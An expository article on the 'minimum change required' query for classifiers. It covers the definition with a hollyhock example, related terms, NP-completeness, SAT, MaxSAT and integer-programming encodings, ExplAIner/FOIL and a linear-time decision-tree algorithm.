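# The smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction: definition, encoding and computational cost

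## What exactly does the query ask?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "grant" or "refuse", or "ill" or "healthy". The description is a list of features, such as an applicant's income band or whether a plant has heart-shaped leaves. The minimum change required (MCR) for a case is the smallest number of features whose values must change for the label to change. Researchers compute it to explain individual decisions and to measure how fragile those decisions are. The amount of computation needed varies greatly between kinds of classifier.

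People who have just been refused something ask the same question in everyday words. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. Someone in that position wants to know the least she would have to change to be accepted. The dispute reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, whereas just handing over an algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. MCR needs an exact definition of "small" because it concerns the *smallest* variation, which the press release does not mention.

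### The definition

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) introduced the query under its present name in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They work with yes/no features and two labels. An instance is a string of n zeros and ones, one for each feature, and a model M is a function that maps each instance to 0 or 1. The Hamming distance d(x, y) between two instances is the number of features in which they differ. To flip a feature is to change its value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The query is as follows.

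> **Minimum change required (MCR)**
> Input: a model M, an instance x and a whole number k.
> Question: is there an instance y with d(x, y) ≤ k and M(y) ≠ M(x)?

The number k is the maximum number of features that may change. Every feature counts equally toward this limit, and the definition does not require y to describe a person or a plant that could exist.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a toy classifier meant to recognize common hollyhocks from four features: (1) deciduous foliage, (2) heart-shaped leaves, (3) large flowers and (4) a light green stem. It classifies a plant as a hollyhock if the plant has feature 1 together with either feature 2 or both of features 3 and 4. It therefore returns 1 on five of the sixteen possible instances: 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

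The instance x = 0000 is a plant with none of the four features, and it gets the label 0. With k = 0, the only candidate for y is x itself, so the answer is No. With k = 1, the new candidates are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. All of them get 0, so the answer is still No. With k = 2, the candidate 1100 gets 1, so the answer is Yes. The minimum change from 0000 is therefore 2, achieved by flipping features 1 and 2. The instances 0001 and 0010 also need two flips, and the other thirteen need one.

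The minimum is defined through a yes/no question because problems in complexity theory are usually stated in that form. A Yes at budget k remains a Yes at every larger budget, so the minimum is the smallest budget that gives a Yes. To find it, one first asks with k = n. If the answer is No, M gives every instance the same label, so no change can flip the prediction. Otherwise, each further question can halve the range of possible budgets, so about ten questions are enough for a thousand features.

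We can also use yes/no answers to find a minimum change itself. If the minimum is 2 or more, flipping a single feature i leaves the label unchanged, so we can put the query to the altered instance with a budget one smaller than the minimum. If the answer is Yes, some minimum change includes i, so we keep the flip and continue from the altered instance. If the answer is No, no minimum change includes i, so we undo the flip and leave i alone from then on. When only one flip remains, we find it by running M on each candidate. In the hollyhock example, flipping feature 4 first gives 0001, whose four neighbours all get the label 0, so we rule out feature 4. Flipping feature 1 gives 1000, which is one flip away from 1100, where the label changes. The procedure needs at most one query per feature, so a fast method for answering the yes/no query also gives a fast way to find a minimum change. Conversely,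 if we can compute the minimum, we can answer the yes/no query by comparing it with k.

Even when the minimum change is 2, a larger change may leave the label unchanged. For example, flipping features 2, 3 and 4 of the plant 0000 gives 0111, which still has label 0. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) treat the distance to the farthest instance with the same label as a separate query, the maximum change allowed. For 0000 that distance is 3. The two distances constrain each other only loosely, since the minimum change required can exceed the maximum change allowed by at most one.

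### Minimum and subset-minimal changes

So far the answer has been a number or an instance, but much of the literature works with the set of features involved. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a set S of features contrastive if changing the values of features in S, while keeping all others as they are in x, can change the prediction. For 0000, the set {1, 2} is contrastive. So is {1, 2, 3}, because feature 3 can keep its value. In general, a contrastive set remains contrastive when features are added, so only small sets are informative. "Small" has two meanings here.

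A minimum set has the fewest elements of all contrastive sets, while a subset-minimal set is a contrastive set that contains no smaller one. Every minimum set is subset-minimal, but the hollyhock classifier shows that the converse is false. From 0000, flipping features 1, 3 and 4 gives 1011, which has label 1. Flipping only two of these features gives 1010, 1001 or 0011, all with label 0, and flipping only one also gives label 0. The set {1, 3, 4} is therefore subset-minimal, but it is not minimum, because another contrastive set has only two elements.

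The gap in size between a minimum set and a subset-minimal one can be as wide as the number of features permits. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if feature 1 is present or if features 2 to n are all present. From the all-zero instance, {1} is a minimum set, while {2, …, n} is subset-minimal with n − 1 elements. Changing every feature in the second set does flip the prediction, but it would be very poor advice for an applicant, who needs to change only feature 1.

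Subset-minimal sets attract researchers because a simple greedy procedure finds them. It starts with all n features and goes through them once, dropping each one if the remaining set is still contrastive. The result depends on the order. In the hollyhock example, dropping feature 2 first leaves {1, 3, 4}, from which nothing more can be dropped, whereas dropping 3 and then 4 leaves {1, 2}. MCR requires the smallest set, and the procedure can't determine in advance which order will produce it.

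### More than two values, more than two labels

In practice, features often have more than two values. The distance must then count the features whose values differ, however large the difference, so changing from one blood type to another counts as one change, as does raising income by one euro or by a million. Bassan and colleagues' definition covers both discrete and continuous features, and the minimum is still a number of features.

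Choosing which features to change determines the new instance only when the features are yes/no. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives a medical example in which changing a patient's weight class to underweight and blood type to O flips the decision, but changing them to underweight and AB does not. A usable answer therefore has to name the new values as well as the features, which makes the search larger. With v values per feature, each choice of j features leads to (v − 1)^j new instances instead of one. For example, there are 120 ways to change exactly three of ten yes/no features, but 7,680 if each feature has five values.

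Translating such features into yes/no features also needs care because it can inflate the Hamming distance. If "type A", "type O" and "type AB" are separate features, changing from A to O switches one off and another on, so a single change counts as two flips.

When there are more than two labels, MCR as defined above accepts any y whose label differs from that of x. But a patient whom a classifier has assigned disease type 2 may want to know specifically why the answer was not type 0. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) handles this by merging all the other types into one class, "not type 0", which reduces the problem to two labels, and looking for the minimal changes that take the patient out of that class. The smallest change that reaches a target label can never be smaller than the smallest change that reaches any different label, since every instance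 that reaches the target also leaves the original label.

### Names in use

This quantity has several names, some with more than one meaning. The name "robustness" is older than "MCR". Shih, Choi and Darwiche's *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) used it when studying the query for ordered decision diagrams, a restricted kind of flow chart. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) define the robustness of an instance as its Hamming distance to the nearest instance with the other label, or infinity if M is constant. They define the robustness of the whole model as the average over all inputs, which is 19/16, or about 1.19, for the hollyhock classifier. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) also uses the word for the number of features needed to flip a decision. In work on image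 classifiers, however, "robustness" usually concerns small shifts in real-valued inputs.

The term "counterfactual explanation" is used less consistently. Audemard and colleagues use it for an instance with the other label at the smallest possible Hamming distance, which is exactly a solution to MCR. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) report that the literature also uses the term, alongside "contrastive explanation" and "necessary reason", for a change that is only subset-minimal. They describe MCR as the result of requiring smallest size instead of subset-minimality. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) draws the same connection and uses the term "cardinally-minimal contrastive reasons", where "cardinality" means the number of elements in a set.

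Arenas and colleagues instead describe a contrastive explanation by the part of the instance that stays fixed. The smallest change leaves the largest part fixed, so they call it a *maximum* contrastive explanation. The table applies the various names to one instance.

| Name | What it denotes | For the hollyhock classifier at 0000 |
|---|---|---|
| MCR | Yes or No for a budget k | No for k = 0 and 1, Yes from k = 2 |
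| Robustness | The smallest distance | 2 |
| Counterfactual explanation, as in Audemard and colleagues | A nearest instance with the other label | 1100 |
| Contrastive explanation, subset-minimal | A set of features with nothing to spare | {1, 2} or {1, 3, 4} |
| Contrastive explanation, cardinality-minimal | A smallest set of features | {1, 2} |
| Maximum contrastive explanation, as in Arenas and colleagues | The largest part that can stay fixed | Features 3 and 4, both at 0 |

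The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features that, when held at their values in x, fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that a set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason. For example, holding feature 1 at 0 guarantees the prediction "not a hollyhock", so no change confined to features 2, 3 and 4 can flip it.

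### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

With four features, one can test every instance. With 100 yes/no features there are about 1.3 × 10^30 instances, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Computational complexity theory studies whether a faster method exists by measuring how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For MCR, the input is x, k and the full written description of M.

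A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. For an input of size 10,000, the square is 100 million steps, which a computer can finish in well under a second. Exhaustive search takes exponential time because its work doubles with every added feature, so it soon becomes impractical on any computer. Theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and they call the class of such yes/no problems P, or PTIME.

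NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. MCR is in NP for every model that can be run in polynomial time. The evidence is the instance y, which can be checked by counting the features in which it differs from x and running M on both. For example, 1100 shows that two flips suffice for 0000. A no-answer generally has no such short evidence, because it is a claim about every instance within the budget. Shi and colleagues ask the reverse question, whether an instance is at least a given number of flips away from the other label. Their version is in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence.

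Theorists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, which is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A translates into problem B, a fast method for B gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The usual starting point is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula is normally in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or negated variables.

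Audemard and colleagues reduce SAT to MCR. They start with any CNF formula α over features 1 to n − 1, then add a feature n and a clause that fails only when all n features are 1. The enlarged formula serves as a classifier that returns 1 when the formula is true. The starting instance x = 11…1 gets the label 0 because it fails the new clause. If some assignment makes α true, the same assignment with feature n set to 0 gets the label 1. If no assignment does, every instance gets 0. MCR with budget n therefore returns Yes exactly when α is satisfiable. For example, if α is "feature 1 or feature 2", the starting instance 111 gets 0 and its neighbour 110 gets 1.

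A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, so the translation above makes MCR NP-complete for classifiers in the form of CNF formulas. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson says the analogue was long considered a warm-up for the main problem (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Hardness results for MCR rest on the assumption that P and NP differ, which most theorists believe. They also concern the worst cases in a family of models, so a particular instance of a particular model may be easy.

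### One function, several descriptions

Since the input includes the description of M, the cost of the query depends on how someone has written the classifier down, and not only on which instances it accepts. Audemard and colleagues write the hollyhock classifier in seven ways. Four of them matter most here:

- As a decision tree, it tests feature 2 first. If feature 2 is present, feature 1 decides. If it is absent, the plant must pass tests for features 1, 3 and 4 in turn.
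- As a rule list, it applies the first rule that fits: features 1 and 2 give 1; no feature 1 gives 0; features 3 and 4 give 1; anything else gives 0.
- As a random forest, it consists of several decision trees, and the label is 1 if a strict majority of them return 1.
- As a neural network, it has three hidden units. One fires if feature 1 is present, another if feature 2 or 3 is, another if feature 2 or 4 is. The output unit fires only when all three do.

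These models all agree on the label of each plant, so the minimum change from 0000 is 2 for all of them. For larger models, the effort needed to find the minimum depends on the type of model. Audemard and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method finds a nearest instance with the other label for decision trees. They prove that the task is NP-hard for rule lists, random forests and the neural networks they study.

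A network can always be converted into a decision tree so that the fast method applies, but the tree may be vastly larger. Suppose 40 features come in 20 pairs, and the classifier returns 1 when every pair has at least one feature present. A network built like the hollyhock one needs 20 hidden units and an output unit, while a decision tree needs more than a million leaves. Consider the 2^20 = 1,048,576 instances with exactly one feature present in each pair, all of which get the label 1. Any two of them differ on some pair, and they disagree on both of its features. If they ended at the same leaf, the path to that leaf could not test either feature. Removing both features from one of the instances would then lead to the same leaf, although the correct label would now be 0. Each of these instances therefore needs its own leaf.

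In the extreme case, the classifier is written as a complete table with one row per instance. A single pass through the table finds the minimum change for any classifier, in time polynomial in the table's size, but the table has 2^n rows for n binary features.

Complexity results about MCR therefore always concern a family of descriptions. Barceló and colleagues compared three model classes: free binary decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may merge, with no feature tested twice on a path), linear models, and neural networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs plus a constant. They studied MCR alongside two other queries, finding a smallest sufficient reason and counting how many completions of a partly specified instance get the label 1, and proposed the computational complexity of answering such queries as a formal proxy for how interpretable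 a class is. They found that MCR can be solved in polynomial time for the diagrams and the linear models but is NP-complete for the networks.

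## How is the query turned into a satisfiability problem?

Because MCR is in NP and SAT is NP-complete, the query can be translated into a CNF formula for every model that runs in polynomial time, including ReLU networks. We can then use a SAT solver, which either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. Solvers often need far fewer steps than exhaustive search, although the translation does not remove the worst cases.

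The formula describes an unknown instance y. Its clauses encode the model's output on y, require that output to differ from M(x), mark each feature in which y differs from x, and allow at most k marks.

### Clauses for the model

The features of y are y1, …, yn. The hollyhock classifier returns 1 when y1 ∧ (y2 ∨ (y3 ∧ y4)) is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This formula still has to be converted into an AND of clauses. Multiplying it out would work here, but doing so can produce too many clauses for larger formulas. For example, (p1 ∧ q1) ∨ … ∨ (p20 ∧ q20) turns into 2^20 = 1,048,576 clauses, one for each way of picking one variable from each pair.

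The usual remedy is the Tseitin translation, which gives each intermediate result its own variable. In the hollyhock case, a stands for y3 ∧ y4, b for y2 ∨ a, and c for the output, y1 ∧ b. Three clauses tie each variable to its definition. For a, the clauses ¬a ∨ y3 and ¬a ∨ y4 (¬ means "not") prevent a from being true unless both features are present, and a ∨ ¬y3 ∨ ¬y4 prevents it from being false when they are. The number of clauses grows only in proportion to the size of the model's description, so the formula with 20 pairs needs 81 clauses instead of a million.

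The instance x = 0000 has label 0, so we add the clause c to require label 1. The formula so far is:

| Purpose | Clauses |
|---|---|
| a equals y3 ∧ y4 | ¬a ∨ y3; ¬a ∨ y4; a ∨ ¬y3 ∨ ¬y4 |
| b equals y2 ∨ a | ¬b ∨ y2 ∨ a; b ∨ ¬y2; b ∨ ¬a |
| c equals y1 ∧ b | ¬c ∨ y1; ¬c ∨ b; c ∨ ¬y1 ∨ ¬b |
| The output is 1 | c |
| d_i is true exactly when y_i differs from x_i = 0 (for i = 1 to 4) | ¬d_i ∨ y_i; d_i ∨ ¬y_i |

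The first nine clauses determine a, b and c once y1 to y4 have values, so satisfying them amounts to running the classifier. The difference clauses depend on x. For a feature with x_i = 1, they would be d_i ∨ y_i and ¬d_i ∨ ¬y_i.

The clauses depend on how the model is represented. A decision tree needs no auxiliary variables, because we can require label 1 by forbidding every path that ends in 0. The hollyhock tree has four such paths. For example, the path for plants with neither feature 2 nor feature 1 gives the clause y2 ∨ y1. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) starts from a classifier compiled into an ordered decision diagram and encodes the diagram in CNF.

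Encoding a random forest with T trees requires an output variable for each tree and a constraint that more than T/2 of these variables are true. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) encodes forests using only clauses. Earlier encodings of neural networks and of boosted trees, whose votes carry different weights, required arithmetic. According to *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, the explanation methods that handle the most trees convert the forest into a symbolic encoding and pass it to a SAT or MaxSAT solver.

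### Counting the changes

A cardinality constraint limits the number of changes by requiring that at most k of d1, …, dn be true. The obvious encoding uses one clause to forbid each set of k + 1 simultaneous changes. With a limit of ten changes among a thousand features, this takes about 2.4 × 10^25 clauses.

A sequential counter does the same job with far fewer. It goes through the features in order and keeps a running total in new variables s(i, j), where s(i, j) means "at least j of the first i features have changed". For k between 1 and n − 1, four kinds of clause are enough:

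- ¬d_i ∨ s(i, 1), for i from 1 to n − 1: a change at feature i brings the total to at least 1.
- ¬s(i − 1, j) ∨ s(i, j), for i from 2 to n − 1 and j from 1 to k: the total never falls.
- ¬d_i ∨ ¬s(i − 1, j − 1) ∨ s(i, j), for i from 2 to n − 1 and j from 2 to k: a further change raises the total by one.
- ¬d_i ∨ ¬s(i − 1, k), for i from 2 to n: once the total has reached k, no further feature may change.

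This adds k(n − 1) variables and 2nk + n − 4k clauses. Ten changes among a thousand features now require 9,990 new variables and 20,960 clauses.

### Solving the hollyhock formula

With k = 1, the counter adds three variables and eight clauses, for a total of 14 variables and 26 clauses. The clause c makes c true. The clauses ¬c ∨ y1 and ¬c ∨ b then make y1 and b true, and y1 makes d1 true. The counter's clauses then make s(1, 1), s(2, 1) and s(3, 1) true. Only one flip is allowed, so d2, d3 and d4 must be false, which makes y2, y3 and y4 false, and therefore a as well. But because b is true, the clause ¬b ∨ y2 ∨ a requires y2 or a to be true. Each step followed from a clause with only one option left, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and no single flip changes the label.

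With k = 2, there are 17 variables and 30 clauses. The solver again finds that y1, b and d1 are true, but now it can choose between y2 and a. Suppose it first sets a to true. This forces y3 and y4 to be true, which brings the number of changes to three and violates the counter clauses. The solver backtracks and sets a to false, which forces y2 to be true. Features 1 and 2 account for the two allowed changes, so y3 and y4 must be false, and all 30 clauses hold. The values of y1 to y4 give the instance 1100, and the difference variables that are true, d1 and d2, identify the features to flip.

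To check whether another change of the same size exists, we add the clause ¬d1 ∨ ¬d2, which rules out the solution just found. The formula for k = 2 then becomes unsatisfiable, so 1100 is the only instance with label 1 within two flips. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes the same technique for listing smallest sufficient reasons, using a clause to exclude each solution found and a cardinality constraint to keep the size fixed.

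### Finding the smallest budget

Each call to the solver answers the query for one k, so finding the minimum by binary search takes about log₂ n calls. The solver also returns an instance with every yes-answer, which can speed up the search. If a call with k = 500 returns an instance seven flips away, the minimum is at most seven, so the search can skip the values of k from 8 to 499.

Searching upward from k = 1 can be better than binary search when the minimum is likely to be small. It takes as many calls as the minimum itself, so an answer of 2 or 3 among a thousand features takes two or three calls, compared with about ten for binary search. It also keeps the counter small. Whatever the order, the search has to show that a flip is possible at the minimum and impossible at the budget just below it.

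A MaxSAT solver can do this search itself. It takes hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, which carry weights, and looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and minimizes the total weight of violated soft clauses. For MCR, the hard clauses encode the model and require the other output. The soft clauses are "y_i = x_i", one per feature, each with weight 1, so the minimum violated weight is the minimum number of changed features. The hollyhock query has ten hard clauses and the four soft clauses ¬y1, ¬y2, ¬y3 and ¬y4. The solver returns 2, with 1100 as the instance. The encoding no longer needs difference variables or a counter, because the solver adds up the violated weights.

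This form also prevents double counting when a feature such as blood type is split into several yes/no variables. Hard clauses allow exactly one type to be true, and the feature's only soft clause states the patient's current type, so any change of type counts as one change. Izza and Marques-Silva's encoding of random forests likewise has one soft clause per feature, however many values the feature can take. Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from three yes/no features and the patient's weight. The forest predicts disease for a patient with blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70, and violating the single soft clause for blocked arteries is enough to flip the prediction.

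### Conflicts between soft clauses

In the hollyhock query, a solver can rule out a smaller change without trying every instance. The hard clauses contradict ¬y1 on its own, since every hollyhock has feature 1. They also contradict ¬y2 and ¬y3 together. These two conflicts share no soft clause, so every solution must violate at least two soft clauses.

Such conflicts are also called sufficient reasons. For instance, holding features 2 and 3 at 0 guarantees the label 0. A contrastive set must contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because any reason whose features all stay unchanged would keep the label the same. For 0000, the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The subset-minimal sets containing at least one feature from each are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, which are exactly the subset-minimal contrastive sets from the definition.

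The same clauses can therefore be used for two different tasks, and one has to check which task a method performs. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) lists each set of soft clauses whose removal restores consistency, provided that removing only some of them would not. This method would return both {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. MCR requires the set with the lowest total weight, which a MaxSAT solver searches for.

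In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) use the link between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets to find a smallest contrastive set without encoding the model in clauses. Their method needs only a separate program that decides whether changing a given set of features can flip the label. The method keeps a list of known sufficient reasons and repeatedly proposes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. If changing the proposed features can flip the label, they form a smallest contrastive set. If not, the remaining features form a sufficient reason, which the method reduces to a subset-minimal one and adds to the list.

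On 0000, the method starts with an empty list of reasons, so it first proposes the empty set, which cannot flip anything. Suppose the first reason found is {1}. The next proposal, {1}, also fails and yields, say, {2, 3}. The proposal {1, 3} contains a feature from each reason but still fails, and the remaining features form the reason {2, 4}. The smallest set that contains a feature from all three reasons is {1, 2}, which flips the label. No proposal is larger than the true minimum, so the search gives a valid lower bound even if it stops early. However, Izza and Marques-Silva report that, for speed, people prefer an off-the-shelf MaxSAT solver for smallest contrastive sets and use this kind of refinement more often for smallest sufficient reasons.

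### When the model contains arithmetic

Pure SAT suits models built from yes/no tests and simple counting. Weighted sums are harder to encode. If the features are yes/no, clauses can still express the binary addition, but the formula grows with the number of digits in the weights. Real-valued inputs are a further problem when the model adds them up, because yes/no variables don't naturally represent real numbers. Decision trees avoid this problem because they only compare an input with thresholds, so the encoding only needs to record which of a finite set of intervals the input falls in.

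Integer programming handles sums directly. An integer program minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. (With a mixture of whole and real variables, the name is mixed-integer programming.) For the hollyhock network of Audemard and colleagues, the query from 0000 is:

> Minimize y1 + y2 + y3 + y4
> subject to y1 ≥ 1, y2 + y3 ≥ 1 and y2 + y4 ≥ 1,
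> with every y_i equal to 0 or 1.

The three inequalities are the conditions under which the three hidden units fire. Adding the first two gives y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 2, so every solution has at least two 1s. The solution 1100 has exactly two, so it is minimal.

A ReLU unit needs one extra yes/no variable, because its output h = max(0, z) follows one of two linear rules. Suppose z always lies between −L and U, with L and U positive. With a variable p that is 0 or 1, the following inequalities force h to equal max(0, z):

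> h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ Up, h ≤ z + L(1 − p)

If p = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z, which the first allows only when z is not negative. If p = 0, the first and third give h = 0, which the second allows only when z is not positive. Each hidden unit needs its own p, so a network with a thousand hidden units adds a thousand yes/no choices to those about the features.

For a real-valued feature that can move by at most R_i, the inequalities y_i − x_i ≤ R_i·d_i and x_i − y_i ≤ R_i·d_i force d_i to be 1 whenever the value changes. Minimizing the sum of the d_i then minimizes the number of changed features, regardless of how far each one moves. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) uses mixed-integer programs for tree ensembles with features of several types.

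A third option is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which keeps the clauses but allows arithmetic statements in them. For example, a clause can be "feature 3 is absent, or 0.5·y1 − 1.2·y2 > 0.1". SMT suits models that mix many logical cases with some arithmetic, and its solvers can handle linear arithmetic exactly. The MaxSAT form also works in SMT, with soft clauses that keep each feature at its old value.

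For large networks, an existing verifier can also handle the arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva used the verifier MN-BaB with the integer-programming solver Gurobi in their 2024 experiments on image classifiers. They checked whether letting a given set of pixels vary could produce another label within a fixed distance of the image. The resulting sets were subset-minimal, so they give only an upper limit on the minimum change.

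### What a yes and a no certify

A satisfying assignment contains the instance y, which anyone can check against the classifier. This check does not depend on the solver or the encoding, so it would reveal a wrong instance caused by a mistake in either.

Many SAT solvers can output a proof when they find that a formula is unsatisfiable. The proof is a list of new clauses that ends in a contradiction, where each clause follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A separate, much simpler program can check every step. The argument for k = 1 above, which ran from the clause c to the violated clause ¬b ∨ y2 ∨ a, is a small proof of this kind. For harder formulas, the proof may be exponentially long.

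The proof also covers only the formula, so if the clauses misrepresent the model, for instance because someone rounded its weights, the proof is about a different classifier. Similarly, integer-programming solvers usually compute with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, which can matter when an instance lies very close to the boundary between two labels. A refused applicant can confirm that a proposed change to two entries works by resubmitting the application, but needs both the proof and a reason to trust the encoding to know that no single change would have been enough.

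### Writing the query in a declarative language

A slightly different query would require changing the encoding by hand, so several researchers have described the desired answer in a higher-level language and left the search to a general solver. One such language is answer set programming, in which the user writes rules and a solver looks for a set of facts that satisfies them. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) gives a program for random forests that selects features to flip, finds the leaf that the altered instance reaches in each tree, and requires enough trees to predict a different label from the original. The underlying definition requires the change to be subset-minimal.

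Geibinger and colleagues also use answer set programming, and their formulation does lead to a smallest change. They look for three CNF formulas with the smallest total length: one for what is particular to the actual case, one for what is particular to the alternative, and one for what both share. For 0000 and 1100, the two particular formulas each contain features 1 and 2, and the shared formula contains features 3 and 4, so the total length is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For 0000 and 1011, it is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. A changed feature appears twice and an unchanged one once, so the shortest description belongs to a nearest instance. Geibinger and colleagues prove this for all complete instances.

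Arenas and colleagues go further with ExplAIner, a language in which MCR and many other explanation queries are fixed formulas, evaluated with the model and the instance as data. An earlier language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), was designed for the same purpose. FOIL formulas describe partial instances, in which some features have no value. They can express that the model assigns the label 1 to a complete instance, and that one partial instance is part of another.

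FOIL is too weak in one respect and too powerful in another. It is too weak because it can't compare sizes in general. Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula defines a smallest sufficient reason, even for decision trees. Their proof uses classifiers that return 1 when either of two groups of features is completely present. When all features are present, each group is a sufficient reason, and the smaller group is the smallest sufficient reason. If the groups are large enough, any fixed FOIL formula fails to distinguish two groups of equal size from two groups whose sizes differ by one. MCR also depends on comparing sizes, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

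However, some FOIL formulas are too hard for a SAT solver to evaluate efficiently. FOIL allows any alternation of "there is" and "for every", and each further alternation can lead to a harder class of problems. These classes form the polynomial hierarchy, which has NP at its first level. For every level, Arenas and colleagues find a fixed FOIL formula whose evaluation on decision trees is hard for that level. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of SAT calls is not enough to evaluate the formulas for the higher levels.

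ExplAIner adds a relation that compares how many features two partial instances define, and it restricts how quantifiers may alternate. Its two predicates about the model are AllPos, which holds if every completion of a partial instance has label 1, and AllNeg, which holds if every completion has label 0. Its formula for MCR accepts y as an answer for x if their labels differ and no instance labeled differently from x is closer to x than y is. The formula compares distances by comparing how many features each instance shares with x. For example, 1100 is closer to 0000 than 1011 is, because it agrees with 0000 on two features and 1011 agrees on only one.

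If a class of models allows AllPos and AllNeg to be decided in polynomial time, a fixed ExplAIner formula needs only a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model is. Decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit meet this condition. CNF classifiers do not, because deciding AllNeg for them amounts to deciding unsatisfiability. Arenas and colleagues point out that MCR can still be evaluated with SAT calls for CNF classifiers, since its formula doesn't use AllNeg. The formula applies AllPos only to complete instances, where checking it means running the model. A single SAT call can therefore test a proposed answer for any model that runs in polynomial time, by checking whether a closer instance with the other label exists.

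Finding an answer is harder than testing one, and for some ExplAIner formulas a polynomial number of SAT calls is not enough to find one, even on decision trees, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Arenas and colleagues therefore define a fragment, Opt-FOIL, whose expressions have the form "find an instance that satisfies this condition and is minimal in this order". For MCR, the condition is that the label differs from that of x, and the order is closeness to x. Under the same assumption about AllPos and AllNeg, a polynomial number of SAT calls is enough to find an answer to any fixed Opt-FOIL expression.

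The procedure first builds some instance that satisfies the condition, one feature at a time, trying 0 before 1. For the instance 0000, this gives 1011. It then looks for an instance strictly closer to 0000 and finds 1100. No closer instance exists, so 1100 is the answer. Each round reduces the distance by at least one, so there are at most n rounds. If the solver only answers yes or no, each round can take about 2n calls. Real SAT solvers return the instance directly, so the total is at most n + 1 calls. Binary search on the budget needs only about log₂ n calls, but it works only when an answer's quality is a single number. Opt-FOIL also covers orders in which two answers may be incomparable, such as one that compares partial instances by inclusion while ignoring a feature like gender.

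## Why can decision trees and decision diagrams be answered quickly?

In a decision tree, every instance with the other label ends at a leaf with that label, and the tests on the path to that leaf determine which features have to change. We can find the path that requires the fewest changes with a calculation that visits each node once. A CNF formula doesn't show where the nearest instance with the other label is, so a solver has to search for it.

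### The bottom-up calculation

Barceló and colleagues start at the leaves and compute, for each node, the smallest number of features that must be flipped to get from that node to a leaf with the other label. They count only features tested at or below the node.

- A leaf whose label differs from M(x) costs 0.
- A leaf with the same label as M(x) costs infinity.
- An inner node has two children, one on the branch that x follows and one on the other branch. The node's cost is the smaller of two numbers: the first child's cost, and the second child's cost plus 1.

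The hollyhock tree has five inner nodes. For x = 0000, which has label 0, the calculation runs as follows.

| Node | Feature stays 0 | Feature becomes 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 4 | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Feature 1, on the branch without feature 2 | ∞ | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Feature 1, on the branch with feature 2 | ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 (the root) | 3 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

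The root's flip count, 2, is the minimum change. To recover the instance, we follow the branch with the lower count down from the root, which flips feature 2 and then feature 1 and leads to 1100. The root's other branch has a count of 3, the number of flips needed to reach 1011, the nearest hollyhock without heart-shaped leaves. An infinite count at the root would mean that the tree gives every instance the same label.

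The calculation takes time linear in the size of the tree. It also works when branches merge, because the smallest number of flips needed from a shared node onward is the same whichever path leads to it. The earlier classifier, which returns 1 when each of 20 pairs has at least one feature present, needs more than a million leaves as a tree but only 40 inner nodes as a diagram. Each pair has one node for its first feature and one for its second, and both lead to the next pair if their feature is present. Forty comparisons are therefore enough to find that the instance with no features present is 20 flips away from label 1.

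### Testing a feature twice

The calculation is correct because the choices at different nodes do not affect each other. At a node that tests feature i, keeping x's value adds no flips, and changing it adds one. If no node further down tests i again, the minimum number of flips needed from the next node onward does not depend on that choice, so the two counts can be added. Features that the path never tests keep their old values, since changing them would add flips without affecting the prediction.

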